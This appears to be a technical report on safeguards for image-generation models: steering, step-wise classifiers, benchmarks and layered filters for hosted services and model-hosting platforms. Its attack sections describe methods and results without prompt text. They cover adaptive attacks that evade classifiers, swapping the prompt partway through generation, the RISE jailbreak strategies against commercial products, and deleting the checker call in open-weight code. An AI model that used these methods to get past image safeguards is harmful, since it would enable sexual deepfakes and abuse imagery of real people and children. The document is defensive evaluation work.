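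The size of the problem varies by model and type of prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, 18.2% of sexual prompts still produced harmful images when all seven categories were used together, compared with 7.8% when only the matching category was used. There was almost no difference for violent prompts. SAFREE did much worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 63.0% of sexual prompts still produced harmful images with the full list.

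Their remedy is to steer away from one category at a time. At each step, the program computes a direction for every category, finds the one closest in angle to the prompt's own direction, and gives only that category to SLD. On a collection of 3,443 harmful prompts called T2VSafetyBench, this lowered the harmful share from 25.2 to 9.8%. On I2P it fell from 12.7 to 10.2%. FID on harmless captions stayed at about 52. (That can't be compared with the earlier FIDs, because this test used only 1,000 captions and FID rises when there are fewer pictures.)

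Part of the original failure came from the words in the list. When Xiang and colleagues changed only those words, replacing them with synonyms, the share of harmful images from ordinary SLD on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. An operator can try this substitution first because it adds no computation. The full remedy needs a network run for every category and raises the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

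Choosing the category once, before generation, would take less computation. Xiang and colleagues tried this by using GPT-4o to pick a category for SLD based on each prompt. The share of harmful outputs fell to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on another collection. A step-wise classifier such as Wukong, which scores seven categories separately, might choose better because it uses the image as it forms.

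### Changing a picture without telling the user

A user whose request is refused knows it and can complain or rephrase, but a user whose image is steered may assume that the model misunderstood the prompt. In SLD's tests, the medium setting replaced nudity with a bikini, and stronger settings produced something closer to a dress. A painter who wanted a classical nude would have no way of knowing that a safety system had intervened. The operator would also receive fewer reports of false alarms, because users wouldn't know to report them.

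When the classifier flags a harmless request, steering at least gives the user a picture instead of refusing the request, as stopping would. This is an advantage when unsafe requests are rare, because most flags may then be wrong.

Steering can also help when a harmless request leads to an unsafe picture. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short, ambiguous prompts that each named one of 50 countries. Over 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. They attribute this to biased training data. SLD's strong setting lowered the figure for Japan to 12%. A filter that blocked nude pictures would have rejected over three quarters of the results for Japan, though nothing suggests that users making such requests want nudity.

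The evidence that steering preserves the results of harmless requests is weaker than the papers suggest. Schramowski et al., Na et al. and Xiang et al. all measured FID on COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs and are among the requests least likely to trigger a safety check. FID also compares whole sets of pictures, so it can stay the same even if many individual pictures change. A better test would apply steering to harmless prompts that sound risky, such as those in OVERT, and ask people whether each picture still matches its prompt.

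*When Safety Collides* defends larger changes on the grounds that providers put safety before fidelity when a request is malicious. That is reasonable when the operator knows the request is malicious, but when steering starts, the operator has only a score to judge by.

An operator could answer much of the objection by placing a notice next to any picture that steering has changed. Users could then appeal, and the operator could count the mistakes. This would go further than the recommendation from Schramowski and colleagues, who urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly which content it suppresses. An attacker could learn from the notice that the system reacted, but could learn the same from a refusal.

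Steering is unsuitable for the worst content, even when it is disclosed. STG's best result on adversarial nudity prompts still left 8% of pictures unsafe, which is far too many for sexual images of children or fake nudes of real people. An operator has good reason to stop the run for those categories. Steered pictures in other categories still need an output filter, which Schramowski and colleagues also recommend for sensitive uses such as services for children.

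## Testing the classifier against attackers who know about it

A tester can replay attack prompts written to beat other defences, or write new ones to beat the detector being tested. Researchers call attacks built for a specific detector adaptive attacks. The published results for IGD, Wukong and CSTI cover only replayed attacks.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested IGD on prompts from five attack methods, all older than IGD, and report no attack that targeted IGD itself. Liu and colleagues used three of these methods to test Wukong. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* tested CSTI on existing prompt collections, which also include prompts from three of the five methods. FlowGuard's main test compared image models rather than attacks.

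### Why a replayed attack is easier to catch

An attack is a search for a prompt $p$ that produces an unsafe image and also passes the filter:

$$\text{maximise } U(\text{image from } p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(p) < \tau$$

Here $U$ measures how unsafe the image is, $f$ is the filter's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. If $f$ is a text filter, the attacker has a reason to disguise the wording but not the predicted noise, which is what IGD classifies. IGD was slightly more accurate on attack prompts than on plain ones, which suggests that the attack prompts did not work against it.

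Yang, Huang and colleagues expect the predicted noise to reveal an unsafe request however it is worded. This is plausible, but IGD reduces 16,384 numbers to a single score, and CSTI's score is a weighted sum of 128 numbers. An attacker only has to lower either score while keeping the picture unsafe. It is unknown whether they can do this by changing only the prompt, because none of the three papers tests it.

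Repeated attempts help an attacker here, as they do against a prompt filter. If a detector catches 95% of an attacker's prompts and 30% of those it misses produce an unsafe image, each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 53%.

An adaptive attacker should do better than that, because each refusal helps guide the next attempt. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) notes that probing attacks rely on the system's explicit allow-or-block answer, and proposes returning the picture with the harmful regions edited instead of blocking it. This hides the system's decision, but attackers can still see whether they got the picture they wanted.

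### An attack aimed at the detector

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* does include adaptive attacks on its own step-wise classifier, the small network that imitates two image checkers. The attacker makes small changes to the latent during generation, using the model's gradients to find the changes that help most and keeping the total below a fixed limit. The paper tries three goals. The simplest is to make the final picture as unsafe as possible. The second also lowers the classifier's scores $\hat s_k$ at each check $k$:

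$$\text{maximise } U(x_0) - \nu \sum_k \hat s_k$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image and $\nu$ sets how much evasion counts. The third takes the whole defence into account, including the steering that follows a high score.

| Attacker's goal | AUROC | Unsafe cases missed | Final images judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | – |
| Unsafe picture | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| Unsafe picture and low classifier scores | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
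| Unsafe picture despite the whole defence | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

The miss rate rose each time the attacker took more into account, and ended up more than four times as high as without an attack. The paper still concludes that the classifier stays robust. It measures misses against the two checkers that the classifier imitates, so an image that also got past those checkers wouldn't count as a miss. It leaves other adaptive attacks, including black-box ones, as an open question.

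These attackers could change the latent directly. A customer who can only type prompts has much less control, so the figures may overstate what a customer could achieve. They still show that a classifier's ordinary score poorly predicts its score under a targeted attack.

### Changing the request partway through

The same paper tests an attack that starts only after generation is under way. Each run begins with a harmless prompt. At a chosen step, the attacker swaps in a prompt for the same scene with nudity and makes a small change to the latent, computed to make the final picture more unsafe. The test used 200 sexual prompts from I2P and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps. The table gives the share of final images judged unsafe. (The paper counts steps downwards, so its step 35 is about step 15 here.)

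| Defence | No attack | Attack after about 15 steps | After about 25 | After about 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| SAFREE (edits the prompt's vectors) | 21% | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| PurifyGen (edits the prompt's vectors) | 22% | 64% | 69% | 62% |
| UCE (edits the weights) | 23% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| RECE (edits the weights) | 30% | 56% | 61% | 57% |
| SLD, maximum setting | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
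| Learned steering policy | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |

The appendix gives 68% instead of 60% for the undefended model under the earliest attack, without an explanation.

SAFREE and PurifyGen gave almost no protection, presumably because they processed the harmless prompt before the attacker replaced it. SLD at its maximum setting corrects the predicted noise at every step and still failed, so acting throughout the run isn't enough by itself. This conflicts with the paper's explanation that SLD failed because it makes a one-off correction. The learned policy did much better against the first two attacks. Against the last, it had at most three checks left, and nearly half the images were still unsafe.

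The undefended model produced more unsafe images under attack than without one, even though the unsafe prompt was active for only part of the run. Yi and colleagues found that a late prompt loses most of its influence, which would suggest the opposite result. The change to the latent may therefore account for much of the effect, although it is tiny. It is capped at 0.1, while the whole latent has a length of roughly 128 (the square root of 16,384, if its values have a spread of about 1). The paper doesn't test the prompt swap and the latent change separately. Its no-attack figures exactly match its results for another set of sexual prompts, so they may come from different prompts than the attack figures.

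Only a few attackers, such as customers who run their own sampling code on a provider's platform, could do this without also being able to switch off the safety check. Jin and colleagues consider direct attacks on models nearly impossible in practice, which is fair for a service that accepts only text.

The experiment also lacks an output filter, which would check the finished picture however it was made. The paper counts an image as unsafe when its image checkers score it above 0.5. An operator who ran the same checkers as an output filter, with the same threshold, would have blocked every unsafe image in the table. This contradicts the paper's claim that output-level defences cannot deal with this attack.

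### What a single early check can't see

The experiment did not test IGD, Wukong, FlowGuard or CSTI, but the designs of IGD, Wukong and CSTI suggest that they would miss these attacks. All three run their last check by about step 15, when the earliest attack starts. Until then only a harmless prompt has guided the run, so a good detector should let it continue.

A second check later in the run would help, but it would cause more false alarms unless the operator calibrates both checks together. Late detection is less of a problem for a classifier that stops the run than for one that steers it, because steering needs enough remaining steps to change the picture. However, a check close to the last step gets almost the same input as an output filter.

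In an ordinary hosted service, the prompt stays the same throughout generation, but the picture keeps changing after an early check. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* compared previews with finished pictures using CLIP. The similarity passed 0.90 by about step 35 of 50 and 0.95 by about step 40. This score describes the picture as a whole, so a preview could score high and still lack a small weapon or emblem that appears later. An attacker who knows that the only check is at step 10 has a reason to ask for such small details.

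### Offensive words inside a picture

Text is probably the hardest small detail for a step-wise classifier. Older image models drew illegible letters, but newer ones can put readable words on a sign or a T-shirt. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2026), asked four models for pictures containing insults, slurs and sexual terms. They then ran two visual filters on the results, as well as a pipeline that reads the words in the picture and passes them to the text classifier Detoxify. These are the shares of pictures that each one flagged:

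| Image model | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Text recognition and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| Flux | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The visual filters missed most of these pictures. Multiheaded Detector, which screens for unsafe scenes, flagged at most 16% of them. In Jin and colleagues' tests, what appears to be the same detector caught 54% of unsafe images in general.

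Text recognition did far better on all four models, but it fails when a model misspells a word that people can still read. Some of the misses on Stable Diffusion XL may matter less, because it is worse at drawing letters and people may not be able to read a few of the words either. The comparison gives detection rates without false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless signs and posters the text pipeline would block.

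Detoxify flagged all the offensive words in the prompts, so a prompt filter is a good first defence against requests that use such words openly. It is less reliable when a word is harmless in the prompt and offensive only next to a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues found several such words that none of the text classifiers they tried flagged.

The published tests of IGD, Wukong and CSTI report no separate results for words inside pictures. The designs of these classifiers and of FlowGuard suggest that they would have trouble with such words. In a model that shrinks images by a factor of 8, a letter 24 pixels high is only three latent positions high. In FlowGuard's small version of a 1,024-pixel image, that letter would be three pixels high, and the low-pass filter would then blur it further. CSTI averages over the whole picture, so a single word contributes little. IGD and CSTI might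 still react to an offensive word in the prompt, but a text filter can do that without starting the image model.

Until someone tests this, an operator whose policy covers offensive text should read the words in the finished picture.

### What JailbreakDiffBench covers

JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues' benchmark, is a reasonable starting point because it runs attacks against a whole system and has people check the results. Its attack test uses 400 prompts from categories such as violence, hate and disinformation. GPT-4o-mini screens the prompts, Multihead Detector screens the images, and GPT-4o judges whether images that pass both screens are harmful. Five people then label the images by majority vote. The table shows the range of results across seven image models.

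| Attack | Passed both filters | Passed and confirmed harmful by people |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.3–8.0% |
| PGJ | 49.8–52.3% | 1.3–5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.8–8.3% | 6.3–8.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.3–5.3% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.8% | 0–0.5% |

More than half of the DACA prompts passed both filters, but at most 8% produced a harmful image. Counting every prompt that passed as a success would make the attack look more than six times as effective as it was.

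Ring-A-Bell's prompts contain odd strings, which GPT-4o-mini easily recognised. CSTI's near-perfect results on these prompts are therefore for an attack that a decent prompt filter would already have stopped. DACA and PGJ use a language model to reword the request, so their prompts read like ordinary text and are the most likely to reach a step-wise classifier. The papers on IGD, Wukong and CSTI list neither DACA nor PGJ among the attacks tested.

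Jin and colleagues' results depend on a mediocre image filter. They tested several on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe generated images, all labelled by people:

| Output filter | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure's image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% |

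A step-wise classifier could easily beat most of these filters and still be worse than GPT-4o, which is itself no longer a current model.

The benchmark has no check during generation, so its published results don't measure what a step-wise classifier would add. Jin and colleagues also leave closed models, requests that include an uploaded image, and inpainting (redrawing part of a picture) to future work. They excluded copyright from the attack test because people found the verdicts hard to verify.

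Human annotators relabelled I2P, the prompt collection behind much of the evidence on step-wise classifiers. They put 36.3% of its prompts in a category for safe or irrelevant text and 35.1% under copyright. They labelled only 122 of the 4,703 prompts as sexual. IGD's adversarial test started from 200 prompts in I2P's original sexual category, so the annotators must have moved at least 78 of them to other categories. Some of those may still produce nudity, since a prompt that also names an artist or a character could count as a copyright case.

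### A fair test

An operator or an independent tester could combine these lessons as follows.

1. **Let every run finish.** The classifier records its verdict without stopping anything, so that people can label the final image. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people rated 1,500 images and found 89.2% harmful for gore prompts but only 47.6% for sexual ones. Labels taken from the prompts would have been nearly right for gore and wrong about half the time for sexual content.

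2. **Use several seeds for each prompt.** Ten would be enough to compare safe and unsafe runs of the same prompt.

3. **Keep some attack types out of development.** If the developers train or tune on one method's prompts, the test should use a different method, preferably one that gets past the operator's prompt filter. A separate group of prompts should ask for small details and for words inside the picture.

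4. **State what the attacker knows and how often they may try.** A weak attacker sees only pictures and refusals. A stronger one knows the published method and trains a copy of the classifier on an open-weight model, which is realistic for Wukong because its code is public. The strongest has the classifier itself. For each, the tester reports the share of forbidden requests that yield at least one unsafe picture within, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can edit the latent belongs in the test only if the operator's platform allows that.

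5. **Fix the false-positive rate.** The text classifier NSFW-T caught 98% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts in Jin and colleagues' test but only 46% in the one in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. The two tests used different prompts, but the first also accepted a false-positive rate of 14.6% and the second only 5%. The tester should set the threshold on one set of harmless prompts and measure false alarms on another, with risky-sounding prompts in both.

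6. **Run a good output filter on the same images.** It should have the same false-positive rate as the step-wise classifier. The tester then counts how many of the images it misses the step-wise classifier had flagged. If there are almost none, the step-wise classifier can still stop runs early, but it doesn't keep more unsafe pictures from users.

A good result on the fourth point would show only that the tested attacks failed. Testers should therefore put as much effort into the attack as the developers put into the defence, and publish how much effort they used with the result.

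## Combining filters in hosted services and open-weight models

Large hosted services already check both the prompt and the finished picture, so a step-wise classifier would have to catch something those two checks miss to be useful. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip all of these checks. Platforms that host other people's models can enforce checks on the models they run, but not on the copies that users download.

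### What OpenAI and Google disclose

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers block some requests before they reach the image model. A separate safety model, trained to reason about content policies, then checks all text and pictures that go into the image model, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together, meant to catch malicious edits.

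Google discloses less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists filtered training data, several kinds of training and "safety filtering" in the product. It doesn't give the filter's detection rate or its place in the process.

None of the three cards mentions a step-wise classifier, even though OpenAI describes its other safety layers one by one. A company might still keep such a safeguard secret.

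OpenAI also measured how well its layers work together. It ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and let the image model draw them. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and marked 685 pictures as violating the policy. OpenAI then counted how many of those each check would have caught. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

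| Mode | Violating images | Caught by prompt check | Caught by image check | Caught by either | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

If the two checks' errors were independent in standard mode, both would miss 2.9% of the violating images (0.228 × 0.127). The actual figure is 3.9%, because the prompt check caught only 69% of the images that the image check missed. A step-wise classifier would probably share even more of its misses with the image check, since both work from the picture. In this test it could have stopped at most 27 more images, the number that got past both existing checks.

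Thinking mode has a lower detection rate, but unsafe pictures get through at almost the same rate, 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) compared with 27 of 3,112 (0.87%) in the other mode. OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, so there were fewer violating images to catch, and those that remained were apparently harder to recognise. A comparison of two services therefore needs to include the share of requests that end in an unsafe picture on the user's screen, as well as the filters' detection rate.

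The card gives no false-positive rates for these checks, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless pictures OpenAI blocks to reach 96%. The grader is also OpenAI's own and may miss some of the same images as the safety model.

### Products that are not pure diffusion models

Step-wise methods may not work at all for hosted products such as GPT-4o's image generator. In an addendum to its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) describes this generator as autoregressive and DALL·E as a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece (called a token) at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. It doesn't gradually remove noise from a whole picture, so there is no predicted noise or estimated clean image for a classifier to use as input.

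OpenAI's generator may use a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) that feeds a diffusion stage, which makes the pixels. A whiteboard diagram in one of OpenAI's sample pictures for the generator shows this design, but it is only a hint. If the diagram is accurate, a step-wise classifier could read the diffusion stage, but the transformer would probably have settled most of the content by then, and the check would come only slightly earlier than one on the finished picture.

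OpenAI doesn't describe the architecture of Images 2.0 or 2.5 in the models' cards. Google DeepMind calls its model "natively multimodal" and measures its image output in tokens, but doesn't say whether the model uses diffusion. A developer could train a classifier on the half-finished output of an autoregressive model, but that would be a new method that needs its own testing. The published methods suit services that run diffusion or flow-matching models, such as Flux, Qwen-Image or Stable Diffusion.

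### White Circle's attacks on whole products

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) attacked several hosted products through their public interfaces. They work for White Circle, which Infobae describes as an AI security company. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent tests.

RISE is an adaptive attack in which a freely available language model proposes general strategies for writing prompts, a second model scores the resulting images, and the search continues from the strategies that came closest to succeeding. After 2,500 images, the researchers fixed the five best strategies and used them to generate another 1,500. Each prompt produced three images, and an attempt counted as successful if at least one showed explicit female nudity. Members of the research team checked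 the images that the automated judge had flagged.

White Circle later tested two newer models. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news article, reports that the company found both much easier to get past than their predecessors. EURweb gives the figures, relying on the news site Startup Fortune.

| Product in the preprint | Success, automated judge | Success, confirmed by people | Successor | Reported success |
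|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | – | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its three images did, so a 3.3% success rate for prompts means that between 1.1% and 3.3% of images succeeded. The 1,500 images came from 500 prompts, of which about 16 were successful. At that rate, an attacker who already has a good strategy would need about 30 prompts for each success, and the 29 failures would leave traces that the operator can look for.

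The increase for the newer models is less certain than the original results. Neither news report gives the number of prompts behind it. Each figure also comes from a separate search for strategies, and one search may have found better strategies by chance. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put capabilities ahead of safeguards. Watson points out that there is no proof of either explanation.

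OpenAI's own test found the opposite, with Flare showing the user an unsafe picture for 1.04% of sexual prompts and Images 2.0 for 2.07%. Those percentages would fit two and four pictures from a set of 193 prompts, and OpenAI doesn't count the difference as statistically significant. Both results could be right, because a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure the same thing as a search tailored to each product. I would give White Circle's figures more weight as an estimate of what a determined attacker can achieve, but they need a full published account. They also describe a model that is no longer OpenAI's newest, since Images 2.6 came out on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

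Nudity was among the harder kinds of banned image to elicit. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimate that on GPT-Image-2, RISE succeeded with 19% of prompts for graphic violence and 31% for hateful images. On Nano Banana 2, it succeeded with 47% of prompts for self-harm. People agreed less often about what counts as a violation in these categories, but operators still shouldn't assume the low success rate for nudity is typical of the whole policy.

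Across four products, the nudity detector NudeNet recognised only 5 to 24% of the images that people had labelled explicit. These images had already passed the product's own output check, which had removed the explicit images that were easiest to detect. A second output filter of the same kind may therefore add much less than its published detection rate suggests.

The researchers also built a test system from a small Flux model and OpenAI's moderation service. Two older attack methods, trained against a permissive threshold of 0.85, produced forbidden images in 8 to 13% of attempts. When the researchers tightened the threshold to 0.05, both success rates fell to zero. RISE, an adaptive attack, still succeeded with about 3 to 4% of prompts on the strict system, as scored by the automated judge. The researchers don't report how many harmless requests the strict threshold would block.

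### Filters that anyone can remove

CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes Stable Diffusion's output filter as an image classifier based on CLIP. The checker is separate from the generator, which produces the same image whether or not the checker runs afterwards. Anyone who runs the generator on their own machine can delete the line of code that calls the checker.

Users of an open-weight model can also remove a step-wise classifier, because the image model doesn't depend on its output. They can skip steering just as easily. Edits to the weights take more effort to undo, but someone with enough example images can train the removed content back in.

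Developers therefore lose most of their influence over a downloadable model once they publish its weights. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test new models thoroughly before release, according to Watson.

A hosting platform has more control over filtering when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, lets people download models, but it also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors use a model in their browser. Like customers of any hosted service, these visitors send a request and get a picture back, so they can't remove a filter that the platform applies. A letter of 30 July 2026 to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), draws attention to Spaces and to the sample pictures that model creators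 can put on their pages.

### What people asked of unprotected tools

In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tested how much of this control Hugging Face used. It took the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026 and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with a single, undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

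They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. These Spaces received over 1,000 requests in seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress someone. Nearly 7% of the requests for sexual deepfakes involved children.

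Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) caution that a language model made some of the judgements and that they didn't examine private or restricted Spaces. Visitors to a new, unknown editing page may also differ from the platform's other users. But even if the true share were half as high, it would be far above the roughly 1% one might assume for a general image service.

A simple prompt filter's flags are more likely to be correct when a larger share of requests is forbidden. Suppose a filter catches 40% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 610 of 1,000 requests are forbidden attempts to undress someone, it catches 244 of them and wrongly flags about 20 other requests, so 92% of its flags are correct. In a service where 1% of requests are forbidden, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

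A filter would probably catch more than 40% of these requests at first, because the people who wrote them had no filter to avoid and so no reason to hide what they wanted. Once it is in place, some will give up and others will reword their requests, so the platform shouldn't expect the first week's detection rate to last.

### Abuse imagery and the law

Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that count as child sexual abuse material under British law. That was about 40% more than in all of 2025, which implies roughly 4,500 for that year. The count depends partly on where and how hard the foundation looked. It doesn't show which generators people used or whether they had removed a filter.

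Operators use hash matching and classifiers against child abuse images. Hash matching compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, points to fingerprint lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and to a service from the Internet Watch Foundation for eligible small companies. Hash matching works on uploads, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list, so an operator needs a classifier to detect it.

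Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new child sexual abuse material and says their makers publish too little about performance. OpenAI has since offered its own classifier free to vetted organisations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In early internal tests, it cut the number of images that people had to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the company's existing system. Business Standard also reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this is not a separate improvement, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images nearly doubles their share.

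Step-wise classifiers for child sexual abuse material are especially hard to train, because the images are illegal to possess and an ordinary company can't lawfully generate and label examples. It would have to combine detectors that it can train legally, such as one for nudity and another for the apparent presence of a child.

The law is also beginning to cover the tools themselves. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that the EU and the UK have taken steps to ban apps that undress people in photographs. In the EU, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Operators need to check the regulation itself to see exactly what it forbids, and whether the duty falls on the model's developer,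 the app's publisher, or the platform that runs it, which could be a company like Hugging Face.

### Layers for a hosted service

Suppose a company uses a guided 50-step diffusion model on its own servers to generate images and edit photos for users. It forbids nudity and gore, and accepts only text and photographs as input. It receives a million requests a month, 1% of which are forbidden.

A hosted service that accepts uploads should first compare each one with lists of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes this practice and the use of a classifier to detect new abuse material in uploads. Next, a language model should check the prompt and the photograph together, because a request to change the clothes in a photograph may be harmless if it shows a shop mannequin but forbidden if it shows a classmate.

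Most of the remaining budget should go to a capable output filter that checks every picture. In OpenAI's test, the image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, and it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

Whether the company should add a step-wise classifier depends partly on how many harmless pictures it would block. If the company's two other checks miss 3.9% of forbidden requests, as OpenAI's did in standard mode, 390 unsafe pictures a month get through. That is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI tested a different system with prompts designed to cause trouble. Suppose the classifier would catch half of the 390. At a false-positive rate of 5%, stopping every flagged run would block 49,500 harmless pictures to prevent 195 unsafe ones, or about 250 for each. At 0.1%, it would block 990 harmless pictures, or more than five for each unsafe one prevented, because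 the classifier would then catch fewer than half of the 390.

I would therefore install the classifier in silent mode for a month and have people label a sample of the pictures that only it flagged. If some are unsafe, the company can send flagged pictures to a slower output filter and stop a run only at very high scores. When the prompt or upload involves a child, it can stop at a lower score and accept more false alarms. If the company switches to a four-step or autoregressive model, it should reconsider whether to use the classifier before adapting it.

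The last layer of checks applies to the user's account. White Circle's attack needed thousands of images to find good strategies, and even then most prompts failed. A limit on repeated refusals would make such a search slower and easier to notice. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT now pauses an account for 24 hours when it flags an attempt to sexualise children, and restricts the account for longer or closes it after repeated violations. For less serious categories, the company should wait for a pattern of flags before acting, since a single flag is often wrong.

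### Layers for a hosting platform

A platform like Hugging Face hosts thousands of third-party image models. Visitors can run some of them on the platform's computers through a browser, and anyone can download the rest.

The platform should use its own filters to check every request to the models it runs and every finished picture, outside the code that the app's author controls. Bouchaud has proposed such filters, IBTimes UK reports. The platform should start with apps that edit photographs of people, where forbidden requests appear to be common, judging by the test pages. It can also test each new app before it becomes public by sending it a synthetic picture of an adult with a plain undressing request. AI Forensics built a prototype for such tests in August 2026 and used it to find more Spaces that complied.

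A step-wise classifier is a poor fit for most of these apps. The platform would have to connect it to each author's sampling code, whereas an output filter needs only the finished image. An author who controls that code could also feed the classifier harmless data in place of the real intermediate results. A shared classifier like FlowGuard could work for a few popular diffusion models if the platform runs them with its own code and has tested the classifier on each one.

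When users download models, the platform can only control which ones it offers. It can scan descriptions and sample pictures, and remove models made to imitate a real person or to produce sexual images of one. Removal by one platform doesn't achieve much alone. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after another platform, Civitai, had banned them. If platforms shared the fingerprints of the files they remove, each could block identical copies automatically. An uploader can get around that by changing the file slightly, so the platform would still need people to review new models of real people.
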